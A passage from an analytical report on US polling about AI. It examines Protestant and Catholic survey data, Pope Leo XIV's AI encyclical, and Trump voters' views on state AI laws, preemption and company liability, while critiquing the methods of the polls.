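The society's figures are less favorable to AI than Barna's. Only 14% of Americans agreed that AI can help them understand the Bible, and 48% disagreed. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 30% of adults said spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. That is more than twice the share who thought AI could help them understand the Bible, which seems odd. Some of Barna's 30% may trust neither AI nor pastors. The rest of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, or from Barna's sample being unusually keen on AI or unusually ready to agree.

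### Concern about Christianity

From September 2 to 7, 2025, Lifeway Research asked 1,200 Protestant churchgoers whether they agreed with three statements about AI. One was "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity". In total, 61% agreed (30% strongly and 31% somewhat), 28% disagreed, and 11% weren't sure.

Among churchgoers who held all four of Lifeway's evangelical beliefs, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of the rest. The overall figure was 61%, so each group must have made up about half the sample, or about 600 people each. With groups of that size, chance could produce a gap of nearly six points, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of twelve, at least if the panel resembles churchgoers in general.

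Evangelical churchgoers seem warier of AI in church life than other Protestant churchgoers. The evidence for this is better than what the 2023 poll offered, though it is on a different subject. Lifeway classes people as evangelical only if they strongly agree with four statements, so a habit of agreeing could explain why they agreed more with the unfavorable statement about AI. But they agreed less with a favorable one, that a pastor does nothing wrong by using AI to help prepare sermons (40%, compared with 49% of the others). People who habitually agree would have agreed more with both.

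Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers (64%) and Baptists (62%) were also more likely to be concerned than Methodists (48%), as were people with some college but no degree (67%) compared with those with a bachelor's degree (56%). Lifeway didn't adjust for such differences, so part of the evangelical gap may reflect education or region.

### Pastors and their congregations

Pastors are much less comfortable with AI than practicing Christians in general. In Barna's *New Research*, 71% of pastors described themselves as cautious about AI, compared with 36% of practicing Christians. Only 10% of pastors were excited, compared with 32% of practicing Christians. Nearly half of practicing Christians would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, but only 12% of pastors would. On finding meaning or purpose in life, 54% of practicing Christians would trust AI, compared with 6% of pastors.

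Barna's pastors are all Protestant, while its practicing Christians include Catholics, so this isn't exactly a comparison of pastors with their own congregations. Still, gaps of 30 or 40 points are too large for that to explain easily. Pastors use AI less often. Just 16% use it "often" in their personal lives, and hardly any use it "very often". Palm and colleagues found that people who use AI worry about it less, so pastors' lower use may partly explain the gaps. It can't fully explain them, because younger adults, whom Barna describes as among the groups most immersed in AI, were also the most likely to see high risk.

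Another likely reason is that pastors interpret scripture for a living. Among pastors, 94% worry that AI will misinterpret it, compared with 83% of practicing Christians and 74% of all adults. Pastors are also more worried than practicing Christians about AI acting as a replacement for God (79% to 65%), but less worried about AI replacing pastors (63% to 72%), so fear for their own jobs doesn't seem to be their main motive.

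Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more reliable survey of pastors. Lifeway drew a random sample from a list of all Protestant churches and interviewed 1,003 senior pastors by telephone in September 2025, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. It found that 42% use AI for ministry, including 32% who are only experimenting. Another 18% are waiting to see better examples, 18% are deliberately avoiding it and 20% are ignoring it. Barna found that only 13% of pastors don't use AI at all, but it counted tasks such as brainstorming and graphic design, which pastors might not consider "ministry". Barna's online survey also probably missed some pastors who avoid technology, so its respondents may be friendlier to AI than pastors in general. If so, its 72% for "threat" may be too low.

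Lifeway also read the pastors six possible concerns about using AI in ministry and let them choose as many as they liked. The top three were that AI's output contains errors someone must correct (84%), that it is hard to keep AI to reliable sources (81%), and that its programming may be biased (76%). Majorities also chose undisclosed use of AI (62%), plagiarism (59%), and the objection that God has always shared his word through people and AI isn't a person (55%). Evangelical pastors were more likely than mainline pastors to choose this last concern (58% to 51%) and less likely to choose plagiarism (56% to 65%). Lifeway Research director Scott McConnell said in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) that pastors' greatest concerns involve how trustworthy AI's information is.

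Pastors could influence what their congregations think about AI. One in three practicing Christians wants guidance on AI from their pastor, but only 12% of pastors feel ready to give it. Among Lifeway's churchgoers, 42% said they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, and 43% disagreed. A pastor who wanted to preach for limits on AI would have some willing listeners, but Lifeway's list gives little sign that pastors are thinking about limits on AI development.

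### Religious worries and safety worries

The worries in these surveys fall mostly into a few groups.

| Worry | Who was asked | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's influence on Christianity | Protestant churchgoers | 61% | Lifeway Research |
| People losing their faith because of AI | Practicing Christians | 73% | Barna |
| AI acting as a replacement for God | Practicing Christians | 65% | Barna |
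| AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | Practicing Christians | 72% | Barna |
| AI misinterpreting scripture | Practicing Christians | 83% | Barna |
| People using AI without disclosing it | Protestant pastors | 62% | Lifeway Research |
| AI increasing unemployment (2024) | All adults | 51% | American Bible Society |

Only the last row is a worry a secular pollster would be likely to ask about. These pastors worry about preachers deceiving people by using a chatbot for a sermon without acknowledging it, whereas people who study AI safety worry about AI systems deceiving the people in charge of them. The three organizations' announcements report no question about chatbots harming children, people losing control of AI or human extinction. The closest they come is Barna's use of the word "threat," which it doesn't define.

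These polls also don't show whether churchgoers want Congress to act on AI, because they don't report any question about the law. In church surveys, AI "policy" means a congregation's own rules. In a 2025 survey described in Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, 64% of church leaders thought it important for churches to have such rules, and 5% said their church had any. Denominations have also taken positions on AI. Southern Baptists passed a resolution in 2023, and Waggoner (2026) reports that a group of their leaders issued a further statement before the 2026 annual meeting.

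Barna's data suggest that it would be a mistake to count Lifeway's 61% as worried about AI risk. Practicing Christians are more likely than other adults to worry about AI misreading scripture (83% to 74%), but they are no more likely to call AI a threat. If religious worry were simply general worry expressed in religious language, practicing Christians should also be more likely to call AI a threat.

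Differences by age also suggest that the Lifeway and Barna surveys probably measured different fears. In Lifeway's survey, 23% of churchgoers aged 65 and over said they were unconcerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 33% of those aged 30 to 49. In Barna's, Boomers were by far the least likely to see high risk in AI. The comparison is loose because the two surveys cover different populations.

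The worries also differ in content. A pastor who thinks AI makes too many mistakes to be trusted with a sermon worries that it isn't good enough, while most arguments for halting superintelligence depend on the premise that AI will become too capable. Someone could firmly hold the first view and find the second far-fetched. The remedies differ too. A churchgoer who dislikes AI-written sermons can complain to the pastor or find another church, and many evangelicals would be appalled if the government regulated sermons.

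There is a better case for counting the worry about AI replacing God. People who object on principle to machines taking God's place, or who believe that only people can carry God's word, might well object to building something far more intelligent than any human. They could come to support a ban if someone made the connection for them. So far this is a guess, and Palm and colleagues found that more religious people were more worried about AI but no less willing to see it developed, which counts against assuming it.

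Barna asked the same 1,514 adults whether AI is a threat and whether they worry about it replacing God. Without new interviews, it could cross-tabulate the two answers by age and church attendance to see whether the people who worry about AI replacing God are also the ones who see it as a threat.

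## American Catholics and Pope Leo's warnings about AI

Researchers could use Pope Leo XIV's warnings about AI to test whether a religious leader can change what believers think about it. Leo, who became the first American pope in May 2025, has spoken about AI many times, on known dates. If Catholics' opinions changed after one of these warnings and other people's didn't, that would be fairly good evidence that he had persuaded them. He has also openly disagreed with President Trump about AI's dangers, so Catholic Republicans now hear opposite messages from two leaders most of them like.

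Leo's fullest warning is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter of guidance) that he released on May 25, 2026. *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that he urges lawmakers in it to create "adequate regulatory tools". He calls AI a valuable tool but argues that a technology built and governed by a small elite can't serve the common good, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026). He also wants AI "disarmed", meaning freed from military and economic competition and prevented from dominating humanity, without rejecting it. He is asking for regulation and a slower pace, not a ban. On September 28, 2026, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. He answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and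 that people should take them seriously, though he wasn't panicking, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax".

### Catholic opinion before the encyclical

ACS Technologies, a company that sells management software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, of whom 21% (about 315) were Catholic. The company said in *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) that the findings "closely mirror" several themes of the encyclical. Catholics were most receptive to AI that helps parish staff with communication, paperwork and data, and less receptive when it seemed to replace human relationships.

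The margin of error for 315 people is ±5.5 points, or about ±7.2 with weighting as heavy as PRRI's. If the company had surveyed another 315 Catholics after the encyclical, a change of less than about 8 points could have been due to chance, even before accounting for weighting. Changes within smaller groups would be even harder to detect. If a third of these Catholics were Hispanic, the margin for them alone would be almost ±10 points.

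A larger sample would have revealed little more about Catholics' views on AI risk. In *What Catholics Have Told Us About AI*, Poplava explains that respondents rated the ways a local church might acceptably use AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings don't show what they think about regulating AI companies. ACS describes Catholics' answers without giving percentages, and it reports no question about AI's dangers or the law. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. Poplava, who manages the company's Catholic business, advises parishes to explore the AI offered by "trusted ministry technology partners" and mentions a diocese that already uses ACS's own.

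Survey respondents as a whole thought AI was less likely to lie than politicians, lawyers, news anchors or social media influencers, but this doesn't show that they trusted AI much.

National polls from the same spring suggest that many Catholics would have agreed with Leo even before his encyclical. In a Marquette Law School poll from April 8 to 16, 70% thought AI was a bad thing for society overall, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported three days after the encyclical's release that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Catholics are about a fifth of adults, so unless they differ greatly from other Americans, most of them share these views.

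### Polls since the encyclical

No published poll appears to have measured Catholics' views on AI risk or regulation both before and after the encyclical. None seems to compare white with Hispanic Catholics on these questions, or Catholics who attend Mass weekly with those who don't.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center came closest to comparing Catholics' views of AI before and after Pope Leo's encyclical. In two probability-panel surveys, it asked the same core questions of 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19. The encyclical came out roughly midway between the surveys. Annenberg published the answers by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion.

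Other polls provide little evidence of how Catholics viewed AI after the encyclical. Rasmussen Reports listed Catholics separately in its tables for a May 2025 poll of likely voters about AI, but that was a year before the encyclical, and the tables don't divide Catholics into smaller groups. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), a long report on religion and politics, has chapters on immigration, gender and foreign policy but none on AI. CNN found in September 2026 that 71% of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Scanlon (2026) reported that figure in *Washington Letter* for a Catholic news service, but it describes the whole country.

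There is good evidence about what Catholics think of Leo, but hardly any about what they think of his views on AI. Their opinions of him can at least help identify who might listen to him.

### Whom the pope could persuade

Pew interviewed 1,848 Catholics between May 26 and June 1, 2026, starting the day after the encyclical's release. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that 78% had a favorable view of Leo (margin of error ±3.2 points). This included 85% of Catholics who attend Mass at least weekly, 79% of those who go monthly or a few times a year, and 73% of those who seldom or never go. Favorable views were slightly more common among white Catholics (80%) than Hispanic Catholics (75%), mostly because more Hispanic Catholics had never heard of him (15%, compared with 4% of white Catholics).

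The gap between Catholic Republicans' and Catholic Democrats' views of Leo grew from 5 points to 12 in less than a year. In August 2025, 84% of Catholic Republicans (including independents who lean that way) and 89% of Catholic Democrats viewed him favorably. By June 2026, the figures had fallen to 72% and 84%. The share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavorable view rose from 6% to 22%, a change much too large to be due to chance.

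The encyclical probably didn't cause this. Leo and Trump had quarreled publicly in April over the war in Iran, when Trump called the pope "terrible for Foreign Policy". PRRI also found a partisan split in a survey of more than 5,000 adults that ended on May 18, a week before the encyclical came out. The table combines figures from PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* and *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026).

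| Group | Favorable to Leo | Favorable to Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 56% | 34% |
| Democrats | 73% | 5% |
| Republicans | 47% | 79% |
| Catholic Republicans | 67% | 76% |
| White Catholics | 75% | 46% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 64% | 23% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 41% | 67% |

When Pew repeated its own question, Leo's rating among Catholics fell from 84% to 78%. Between PRRI's survey and Pew's, his rating rose by 5 points among both white Catholics and Catholic Republicans and by 11 among Hispanic Catholics, but the two organizations used different samples and answer choices, so the increase doesn't show that the encyclical made him more popular.

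Leo appears to have limited influence among the conservatives who most interest AI campaigners. Fewer than half of Republicans like him, and white evangelicals strongly prefer Trump to him. Protestants can agree with the pope about AI without liking him, but citing him is unlikely to win over many evangelicals and may put some off.

Leo has a better chance of persuading Catholic Republicans. Pew asked whether Leo and Trump had each been too critical of the other. Among Catholic Republicans, 28% thought only Leo had been, 21% thought only Trump had been, and 11% thought both had. The other 40% didn't call either man too critical or didn't answer. Leo is probably most likely to change minds among this 40% and the 21% who faulted only Trump, since people who resent his criticism of Trump have a reason to discount what he says about AI.

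The conflict between Trump and Pope Leo matters less for Hispanic Catholics. *Catholics' support for Trump's agenda has not changed, Pew report says* (Catholic World Report, 2026) reports that 18% of them supported all or most of Trump's plans and policies in Pew's January 2026 survey, compared with 46% of white Catholics. By October, PRRI found that 76% of Hispanic Catholics disapproved of Trump's performance. Trump's dismissal of AI fears won't sway many of them, but most already opposed him, so persuading them of AI's risks would do little to change what his own voters want.

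### Why popularity isn't influence

A favorability rating measures whether people like Leo, and he could be very popular without having changed anyone's mind about AI.

Some Catholic voters like Leo but disagree with him about immigration. EWTN News, a Catholic broadcaster, and RealClear Opinion Research surveyed 1,000 Catholic voters from November 9 to 11, 2025. National Catholic Register's *EWTN News Poll* (2025) reports that 70% viewed Leo favorably and 4% unfavorably. Catholic News Agency (2025) reports that a majority of the same voters supported deporting illegal immigrants on a broad scale, although the country's bishops strongly oppose this and Leo had criticized the deportations several times. Over a fifth of the voters must therefore both view Leo favorably and support the deportations.

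Catholics who regularly attend Mass like Leo more than other Catholics do, but they aren't necessarily more willing to follow the Church on politics. The Church's opposition to the death penalty is well known. In the same poll, 55% of Catholic voters supported the death penalty for murder and 20% opposed it, according to Missouri Catholic Conference's *Poll Reveals Most U.S. Catholics Support Death Penalty and Broad-scale Deportations* (2025). Among regular Mass-goers, 52% supported it and 16% opposed it, with more people unsure.

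Catholics can also rate the pope highly while knowing very little about him. In Pew Research Center's *More than 8 in 10 U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2025), 84% viewed him favorably, but 67% knew only a little about him and 25% knew nothing. AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reports a lower figure, 65%, from a poll two months earlier that let people answer that they didn't know enough about him. Some of Pew's 84% were probably expressing general goodwill toward a new pope, which gives them little reason to change their minds about technology policy.

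Leo can't persuade Catholics who already agree with him, however much they trust him. If 77% of Catholics thought AI regulation was urgent in May, the same share as among voters in general, at most 23% were left to persuade. Leo might have more effect on questions where opinion is more evenly divided, such as how much AI companies should slow down, or on how much people care about the issue. A poll only about whether AI needs more regulation wouldn't detect either effect.

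Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal that supporters take from a trusted leader. Catholic Republicans have received one from Leo and an opposing one from Trump. Some might move toward the pope's view and others toward the president's, so the group's average opinion could stay the same even if many people changed their minds.

Leo could still have more influence on opinion about AI than about immigration. Most voters have had years to form their views on immigration and align them with their party. AI is newer, and the party gaps on it in the 2023 Ipsos poll were small. People with unsettled opinions have more reason to rely on someone they trust. The encyclical also reached far beyond the usual readers of papal letters. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes it going viral, helped by a meme account with more than 3 million followers.

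Leo may also affect policy without changing public opinion. Flores reports that Catholic policy experts see the encyclical shaping discussions in Congress and state legislatures about children's online safety and workers' rights. Some of these experts work for the bishops, so they have an interest in believing this. *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports that Leo appealed directly to Catholic legislators in August 2026 to establish oversight of AI. Polls of Catholics wouldn't measure any effect of that appeal on legislators' votes.

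### What would show an effect

Comparing Catholics before and after the encyclical isn't enough, because everyone's opinion of AI may have been changing. A better method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among people who aren't Catholic:

$$\text{effect} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

Here *C* is the share of Catholics who hold some view, such as wanting AI development slowed, and *N* is the share of non-Catholics who hold it. If *C* rose from 50% to 58% while *N* rose from 50% to 55%, the estimated effect would be three percentage points.

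This takes a large sample because all four percentages have sampling error. Two surveys the size of Annenberg's, with about 265 Catholics each, would give a margin of error of about ±9.5 points before weighting, so only a large shift would be detectable. Two surveys the size of Pew's, each with 1,848 Catholics among 9,750 adults, would reduce the margin to about ±3.6 points, or about ±5 after weighting. Interviewing the same people both times would help further because researchers could see who had changed their mind.

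The method also assumes that Catholics and other Americans would have changed their views by the same amount if Leo had not spoken about AI. That could easily be wrong, because Catholics differ from other Americans in ethnicity, age and region, and news about jobs or data centers might affect the two groups differently. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing Catholics with other people of the same party, age and ethnicity. The encyclical was also successful online, and if it persuaded Protestants and atheists too, subtracting their change would make Leo's effect look smaller than it was.

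Annenberg's first survey may also not be a true baseline. Leo named AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election, a year before the encyclical, so some Catholics may have already responded to him by the time of that survey. In an article published on the day of Leo's September statement, Scanlon notes that warnings from AI executives had recently transformed the news. The next day, Trump announced that technology companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards, as Scanlon reports in another *Washington Letter* (2026). An October poll would reflect the combined effects of all these events.

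An experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. A pollster could randomly divide Catholics into three groups and ask them all the same questions about AI. Before answering, the first group would read a passage in which Leo calls for slower AI development, the second would read the same passage without his name, and the third would read nothing. Comparing the second and third groups would show how persuasive the argument is, and comparing the first and second would show what Leo's name adds. The Institute for Family Studies has tested a quotation from Leo on voters without attributing it to him, which can show whether they like the message but not whether knowing it came from Leo would sway them.

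With 800 Catholics in each group, the margin of error on each comparison would be about ±5 points before weighting. A fourth group could read Leo's statement together with Trump's "hoax" remark, which is closer to what Catholics heard in September. The pollster would need enough Catholic Republicans to analyze separately, because the two cues conflict for them. No published experiment of this kind on Leo and AI seems to exist. Even a large effect might disappear within weeks, so the pollster would also have to reinterview the same people later, without reminding them of what the pope had said.

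## Trump voters on state AI laws and company liability

The church surveys include few questions about the law, so they can't show whether conservative Americans want the government to act on their worries. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) polled the public about AI laws five times between June 2025 and May 2026 and usually reported Trump voters' answers separately.

Its first poll was about a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On June 18, before the Senate vote, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Toscano and Bailey report that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% weren't sure. Trump voters opposed it by 44% to 23%, with 33% unsure,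 and Harris voters by 65% to 14%, with 20% unsure.

If about half the respondents had voted for Trump, the 21-point gap between opponents and supporters has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But opponents were only a plurality of Trump voters. If the unsure third had all come to support the moratorium, 56% would have backed it. Toscano and Bailey write that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it, so many respondents were probably reacting to an idea that was new to them.

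The wording was fairly neutral. It didn't mention children or China and included no arguments for either side, although "block" and "ten years" don't make the idea sound attractive.

A poll from the previous month found a similar gap. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, hired the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,022 voters. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, a gap of 19 points compared with 21 in the IFS poll, though a larger share took a side.

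Common Sense Media was also leading a coalition of 77 organizations against the moratorium, and some of its other questions gave respondents reasons to agree. When told that a ban on state laws could weaken protections for kids and teens, 68% of Republicans said Congress shouldn't impose one, and 78% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Only half of the same Republicans opposed the provision when asked about it directly, so at least 18% rejected a ban when they heard about children but did not oppose the provision itself.

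### Child safety against preemption

In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and YouGov asked 2,000 adults four questions about AI, three of which mentioned harm to children. IFS published the results in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*.

| Position | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not be allowed to deploy chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | 96% | 93% |
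| Families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to harm to their child | 88% | 95% |
| AI companies should have a legal duty to act in users' best interests | 92% | 93% |
| Congress should put guardrails for children ahead of preventing state AI laws | 89% | 95% |

Support for suing is the most informative of these results, because the Republican Party often complains about excessive lawsuits. Nearly nine in ten Trump voters supported a specific legal remedy, which goes further than wanting companies to behave well. However, the question named suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction, and it asked people to assume that the product had contributed to them. Few people would deny a parent the right to sue in that situation. Disagreements over real liability laws usually concern what the parent must prove and whether the company took reasonable care.

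The last row comes from a forced choice between lopsided options. One was to protect children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide", and the other was to stop state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth". If YouGov asked the questions in the order IFS lists them, respondents had also just read about chatbots having sexual conversations with minors.

Congress doesn't have to choose between these options, either. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes a White House framework that recommends both child protection and preemption of some state laws. Many Trump voters probably wanted both but could pick only one, and chose child safety. In November, only 43% of Trump voters told YouGov they opposed preemption. If their views hadn't changed since September, at least 46% would put children's guardrails first without opposing preemption.

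IFS has since described the September result too broadly. Its November article describes the less popular option as legislation to "advance and subsidize the AI industry", but the question did not mention subsidies. The January 2026 report lists the September poll as one of three that found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption, but that poll asked people to rank two priorities and did not ask whether they opposed preemption.

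In September, only two to four people out of 2,000 gave no opinion on each question, while about a third of Trump voters said "not sure" in June and November. Some of this difference must come from the subject, since people find it easier to judge sexual chatbots than the division of powers between Congress and the states. The rest probably comes from the answer choices, because IFS lists no "not sure" option for the September questions.

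The November poll also covered preemption, which Republican leaders were then considering adding to the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports that 57% of voters opposed putting a provision to block state regulation in "a military spending bill", and 19% supported it. Some opponents may have objected to using a military bill for this purpose, but Trump voters answered almost exactly as they had in June.

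| Poll and group | Oppose | Support | No opinion or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Republicans | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| June 2025, Trump voters | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| November 2025, Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |

IFS wrote in its summary of the November poll that "majorities across parties" rejected preemption. This is wrong for Trump voters, of whom 43% rejected it. In all three polls, opponents clearly outnumber supporters on the right, and a large group has no settled view.

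### The survey of 6,200 voters

IFS ran its largest survey in December 2025 and published it the next month. A company other than YouGov questioned almost 6,200 voters, with extra interviews in five states that IFS regards as red (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one it regards as purple (Michigan). Toscano and Stone don't name the company or explain how it recruited people, so it is hard to judge how well the sample represents voters in each state.

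The survey first asked people which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI. Nationally, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". This is a better question than the agree-or-disagree statements in the 2023 Ipsos poll, because it offered as many favorable answers as unfavorable ones. But someone who chose "concerning", a mild word, might still expect AI to do more good than harm.

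Voters then read five statements by public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names. The speakers included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, and David Sacks, who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI. The numbers come from Toscano and Stone and from The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026).

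| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral judgment and respect life | 60% | 8% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI so far works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% | 18% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The country must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% | 21% |
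| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

Hiding the names stops people from siding with a speaker they like, but the statements still aren't comparable, because they differ in subject, length and boldness as well as in their attitude to AI. Leo's statement is about how developers should behave and asks for no law, so Altman could sign it without changing anything at OpenAI. Andreessen's claim that AI is the best thing civilization has made is so extravagant that even people who are keen on AI might disagree. A fairer test would have compared Leo's statement with an equally modest one from the industry, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly.

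The comparison between Hawley and Altman is more useful because both made sweeping claims about how AI affects people's lives. Net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) was +26 for Hawley and +20 for Altman, so voters only slightly preferred Hawley's attack on AI. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are skeptical of "accelerationism", the view that society should develop AI as fast as possible, but Sacks's call to remove red tape also had positive net agreement, at +14.

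The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* reports harsher views among Utah voters. Only 23% agreed with Andreessen, while 40% disagreed, and they split almost evenly on Sacks (30% to 29%). Utah is among the most Republican and most religious states, so these results suggest that praise for AI isn't especially popular with conservatives. However, the results come from just over 500 voters of all parties and have a margin of error of at least ±4 points.

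About 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. Toscano and Stone found strong support among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters. In Utah, 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats backed states' right to regulate. The Republican figure is 20 points higher than the share of Trump voters nationally who opposed preemption in November. Utah may be different, but the phrase "free to regulate" also appeals to people who care about states' rights, and agreeing with it doesn't require them to reject anything their party's leaders want.

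### "Clearly biased pro-AI"

Toscano and Stone expected readers to suspect bias, since IFS has campaigned against preemption. They defend their wording by noting that several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. One called IFS "clearly biased pro-AI". Dozens of the written comments were negative about AI, and very few were positive.

This is weak evidence of neutrality. Even a hundred comments would come from fewer than 2% of respondents, and people who feel strongly are the most likely to write one. Someone who thinks AI is ruining the world may see even a balanced question as biased in AI's favor. Toscano and Stone also didn't formally code the comments. The comments do show that a small group of voters hates AI, which multiple-choice answers can miss.

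A better defense of the survey is that some of its results are inconvenient for IFS. Only 48% of voters rated the claim that chatbots can be good friends for children as mostly or totally false. Separately, 63% opposed AI companions for children, including 23% who would allow exceptions, and another 30% thought companions were all right if they didn't replace human friends. The 48% and 63% are both much smaller than the nine in ten who wanted to ban sexual chatbots. Voters of all parties evidently distinguish between a chatbot that talks to a child and one that abuses a child. A poll with questions only about the second will overstate how much regulation they want.

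### Would a candidate's stance change votes?

The report claims that Trump voters in red states will punish Republicans who support preemption. This claim rests on an experiment in which each respondent read about a hypothetical 2026 candidate for their district, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican. The candidate supported one of three policies, also chosen at random: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve AI data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the "less likely" share from the "more likely" share to get a net score.

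They then sorted the states into three groups by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. The red group contains the 17 states where his share was highest, the blue group the 16 states where it was lowest plus Washington, DC, and the purple group the other 17 states.

Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates nearly everywhere, including Republican candidates among Republican-aligned voters. Republican-aligned voters in red states reacted very negatively to a Republican who supported preemption of state AI laws, while those in blue states favored such a candidate. Nationally, they were close to neutral. Their opposition to preemption was especially strong in Michigan and Louisiana. Supporting faster permits for power plants made little difference to Republicans nationally and had at most a very small negative effect in red states.

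One possible explanation for the divide is that some Trump voters judge preemption by which party runs their state. Preemption would protect a conservative in California from rules made by Democrats, but it would also cancel rules made by Republicans in Tennessee. If so, these voters' answers are weak evidence of how much they fear AI. They might also change their minds if a national law were stricter than their own state's.

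The experiment is better than asking people whether AI will affect their vote, because random assignment allows a fair comparison of the policies. It still has several weaknesses.

Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way because they had already noticed that Republicans in their six focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Researchers who choose a comparison after seeing the data are more likely to pick out a pattern that arose by chance. The groups can also be small. If the survey reached 1,500 Republican-aligned voters in red states, about 250 would have seen each combination of party and policy. If 20% of them answered "more likely" and 35% "less likely", the net score of −15 would have a margin of error of about ±9 points before weighting.

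The meaning of "red state" also changes within the report. Florida is one of the five red states that IFS singled out, but Trump's share there (56%) was too low to place it among the 17 states where he did best, so it should fall in the purple group. IFS did extra interviews in Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, so those states may dominate the red-state result unless the researchers weighted them down. The headline claim also counts conservatives who did not vote in 2024 as "Trump voters."

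The answers also don't measure votes, since someone can be "less likely" to support a Republican and still be almost certain to do so. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt". The report nevertheless concludes that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". This contradicts its own finding that blue-state Republicans favor candidates who support preemption. IFS's summary for the public, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, goes further and predicts that these voters will oppose such Republicans "at the ballot box".

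Early evidence from elections doesn't support that prediction. In May, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund with close ties to OpenAI and to Andreessen's investment firm, had just backed several winners in Republican primaries. The fund, which wants a national AI framework, had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. These victories don't prove that Republican voters like preemption, since a fund can back candidates who were going to win anyway. But they do suggest that support from the AI industry wasn't enough to make a Republican lose.

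### What industry polls found

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, has published polls that seem to contradict the IFS results. In June 2025, the polling firm Morning Consult, working for TechNet, asked 2,065 registered voters whether they would prefer one national policy on AI development or "50 individual states mandating their own". TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports that 71% chose the national policy. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports the same percentage in a repeat survey from November 22 to 24.

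Both surveys then presented a series of statements about China, startups and the burden of conflicting laws, nearly all favorable to a national standard, and repeated the question. Support rose to 76% in June and 75% in November. TechNet's *New Poll* reports that the November figure included 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats. In June, Republicans were the most worried that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to beat China (72%, against 65% of Democrats).

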